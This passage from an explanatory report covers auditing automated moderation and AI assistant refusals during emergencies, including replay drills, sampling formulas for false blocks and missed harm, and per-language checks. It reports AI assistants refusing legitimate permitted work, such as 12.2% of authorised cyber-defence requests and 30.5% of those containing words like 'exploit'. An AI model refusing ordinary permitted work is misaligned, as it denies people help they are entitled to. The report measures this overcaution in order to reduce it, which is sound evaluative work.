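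A low refusal rate alone doesn't show good judgment. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses biology prompts in groups of three that set the same task but differ in the risk of the protein involved. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the riskiest prompts while answering the benign ones, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

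Even this measure depends on disputed labels. One of the riskiest prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which also scores both kinds of error, acknowledges that a biosecurity refusal test has no single correct answer.

A fixed test set can't cover events that happen after it is written, such as a new invasion. XSTest, written in 2023, treats questions about historical events, such as why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, as safe because the events are part of the historical record. Results on a fixed set also don't show how a model handles later language, as Di Bonaventura and colleagues found with hate speech.

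One partial solution is to generate new prompts for every test. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that draws on outside sources, including Wikipedia for harmless questions, and searches them again for each run. An operator could use this approach to turn a morning article about an outbreak into test questions by the afternoon, though the testing would still come after the outbreak had begun.

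Another way to test before an emergency is to use requests that people made in a realistic exercise. *Defensive Refusal Bias* used 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the assistants refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such terms. A provider could have used this result to predict the trouble that Hugging Face's responders ran into four months later.

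### A replay drill

A replay drill tests the whole operation, including the people, on a past emergency. The following version combines the time split with the held-out event.

1. The operator picks a past emergency and restores the system as it was the day before, including the model, thresholds, blocklists, policy text and number of reviewers. The underlying language model must also predate the event, or it may already know what happened.
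2. Engineers replay the posts or requests in their original order. They include content that the platform removed at the time, and attach only the comments, reports and facts that were available at each hour.
3. The duty team watches the alarms and responds under its normal procedure. A second copy of the system runs without any changes.
4. Reviewers label random samples of blocked and allowed content from both copies.
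5. The operator compares false blocks and missed harm by day and language, and records how long the team took to notice each problem.

The unchanged copy matters because an intervention can make things worse. If the team lowers the threshold on the second day, for example, comparing the results with the copy's could show that the change caught 300 more threats but blocked 9,000 more harmless posts.

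If no language model from before the event is available, the operator can replace the names of the virus, places and armed groups with invented ones. This doesn't remove everything a newer model knows about the event, but it tests how the system handles unfamiliar names. The staff may remember the event too, so someone outside the duty team should choose the event, preferably one from another region.

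A replay cannot show how users would have reacted to different decisions. People whose posts were removed might have reworded them, and attackers might have changed tactics. Results from replaying a war are also a poor guide to how a classifier will perform during a disease outbreak, so an operator who expects both kinds of emergency should test on data from each.

### Estimating false blocks

After an emergency, the number of successful appeals is the easiest figure to obtain, but it is a poor estimate of false blocks. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 300 of the removals, and 150 of those appeals succeed. These proportions are close to YouTube's in spring 2020. The 150 successful appeals are consistent with 1,500 false blocks (15% of removals) if one in ten people with a wrongly removed post appealed, and with 3,000 (30%) if only one in twenty did.

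Comparing appeals between groups can be even more misleading. If two communities each lose 1,000 harmless posts, but 10% of people appeal in one and 2% in the other, the first appears to have had five times as many errors. People in the second may have appealed less because they had trouble finding the appeal form in their language.

A random sample of removals avoids this problem. A sample of 400 labelled removals would estimate a true rate of 15% with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from 30%. The reviewers should not see the classifier's score or the outcome of any appeal, since either could influence them. Appeals remain useful for finding clusters of errors that a small sample would miss.

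### Estimating missed harm

Missed harm is harder to measure because harmful posts are rare among those that the classifier didn't flag. If *p* is the true share and *e* the acceptable margin of error, the number of randomly chosen posts that reviewers must label, at 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e².

For a true rate of 0.2% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this gives

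n = 1.96² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.001² ≈ 7,700.

At one minute per post, the work takes 128 hours, or 16 working days for one reviewer. If reviewers label 3,000 posts and find no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding nothing would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. For a sample of *n* posts with no harm found, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

Even these small rates can represent much of the harm. Suppose the classifier correctly blocked 6,000 harmful posts and left a million posts unflagged. A missed-harm rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 harmful posts got through, so recall was 75%. Given the margin of error, recall could be from 67% to 86%.

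Reviewers' mistakes can also outnumber the truly harmful posts when the rate is this low. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless posts as harmful, a sample of 7,700 posts with about 15 truly harmful ones will also produce about 38 false alarms. A second reviewer should therefore check every post that the first labels harmful.

#### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Labelling more of the posts that score just below the threshold saves work, because harmful posts are more common there. The table shows an invented example with the same overall rate of 0.2%.

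| Unflagged posts | Total | Harmful | Posts to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 1,500 (3%) | 1,000 |
| All lower scores | 950,000 | 500 (0.05%) | 2,500 |

Reviewers label a random sample of posts from each group, multiply the share they find harmful by the group's size, and add the results. These 3,500 labels give about the same margin of error as 7,700 from a simple random sample. Without the multiplication, the estimate would be 0.9%, more than four times too high.

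The lower group still needs most of the labels, because a classifier that is confidently wrong about a new slur will put posts containing it there, and a sample taken only near the threshold would miss them. Even 2,500 labels will probably find only one or two harmful posts. If they find none, the group could still contain more than 1,100 harmful posts. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by putting all unflagged posts that contain fast-rising words into a third group and sampling it heavily, whatever their scores.

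### Labels when the facts were unsettled

Both estimates depend on labels, but the truth of a claim may be unknown in the first days of an emergency. About a quarter of the posts in the Twitter 15 collection that Mu and colleagues used are labeled "unverified". An audit also needs this category, because forcing reviewers to choose between true and false makes the error rate look more certain than it is.

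Suppose reviewers examine 400 removals and agree that 40 were wrong, but cannot agree on another 40. The audit should report a false-block rate of 10% to 20%, before adding sampling error. Resolving every disagreement the same way would hide this range. Weidener and colleagues, for example, used the most restrictive label when their three model judges all gave different labels, which can only raise the measured refusal rate. They also marked prompts with low agreement for human review.

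Reviewers should label disputed posts twice, first using the rules and facts available when the system acted, then using what people know now. Removing a report that a bridge had been bombed may have been reasonable on Monday, when officials denied the bombing, even if photographs confirmed it on Wednesday. Reviewers can fairly judge the operator by the first label, and should use the second to decide whether to restore the post.

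### Results by language and group

An overall sample is nearly useless for measuring errors in a small language. If 1% of posts are in that language, a sample of 7,700 contains about 77 of them. Even if reviewers find no missed harm in those 77, the true rate of missed harm could still be almost 4%. An auditor who suspects that a community suffered more errors therefore has to sample its posts separately and use reviewers who know its dialect.

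The tools that measure refusals also have to work in each language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) notes that OR-Bench's automatic refusal detector covers only English. For French and German, the researchers collected typical refusal phrases from the models' own answers in those languages instead of translating the English list. A translated list could miss natural refusals, making the models appear to refuse less often in a language than they do.

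Differences between languages can also come from the reviewers. If Arabic reviewers are stricter than Hebrew reviewers, the same classifier will appear to make more false blocks in Hebrew. People who speak both languages can check this by labelling a shared sample of posts in each language.

### Restoring posts and preserving evidence

An operator can list every removal made under the faulty threshold, blocklist entry or rule, and run the corrected system on all of those posts. Waiting for appeals would leave most wrongly removed posts offline. Suppose the corrected system clears 12,000 posts. If reviewers check 300 of them at random and find none harmful, at most about 1% of the 12,000, or 120 posts, are likely to be harmful. The operator can then restore most of the 12,000 in bulk and keep those about especially dangerous topics for individual review.

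The operator should also lift any limits it placed on an account's reach because of the removals. An evacuation notice restored two weeks late could send people down a road that has since closed, so the few posts like this should return with a clear date or be visible only to their authors. AI companies can't undo a refusal, but they can tell affected users that a request now works.

Some content that should stay hidden from the public must still be preserved. A video of an execution may break the rules and also be the best evidence of who carried it out. If software blocked it at upload, the platform may hold the only copy outside the uploader's phone. Before routine deletion begins, the operator should set aside such files with their original metadata, upload times and account details, and record everyone who opens them. It should also strictly limit access, because the files can identify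 witnesses.

The operator should also preserve its own records of each item's score, the model version and the threshold in force. Without them, nobody can later tell whether a badly set threshold or a bad classifier caused the errors, or build the next replay drill.

### What outsiders can check

Company transparency reports typically give totals for removals, appeals and restored posts. These totals can reveal a sudden change like YouTube's in 2020, but they cover a quarter or half a year, so a week of errors in one country is easy to miss.

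The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their content. All but the smallest platforms must also send these reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records the type of restriction, the rule behind it and whether automated systems found the content or made the decision. Researchers can use the entries to check, for example, whether automated removals for violence rose sharply on the day a war began.

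The database doesn't contain the removed posts, so it can't show whether the removals were right. It also has no entries for harmful posts that a platform left up. Because the law protects users in the EU, decisions that affect only people in Gaza or Sudan may never appear in it.

The same law requires very large platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official language of the member states. Arabic, Hebrew and Ukrainian are not among these, so the figures may be missing for the languages of the people most affected by a war outside the EU. The law also provides for yearly independent audits and lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. A researcher with that access could ask for random samples of removed and unflagged posts to estimate the rates of both errors.

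AI assistants are easier to test from outside, since anyone with an account can send the same harmless questions every day and record the answers. The tests have to run during the emergency, because providers can change a model without changing its name. Of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment, only one had a fixed version that others could retest later. Outsiders still can't measure how often assistants refuse real users, because only the provider knows what people asked.
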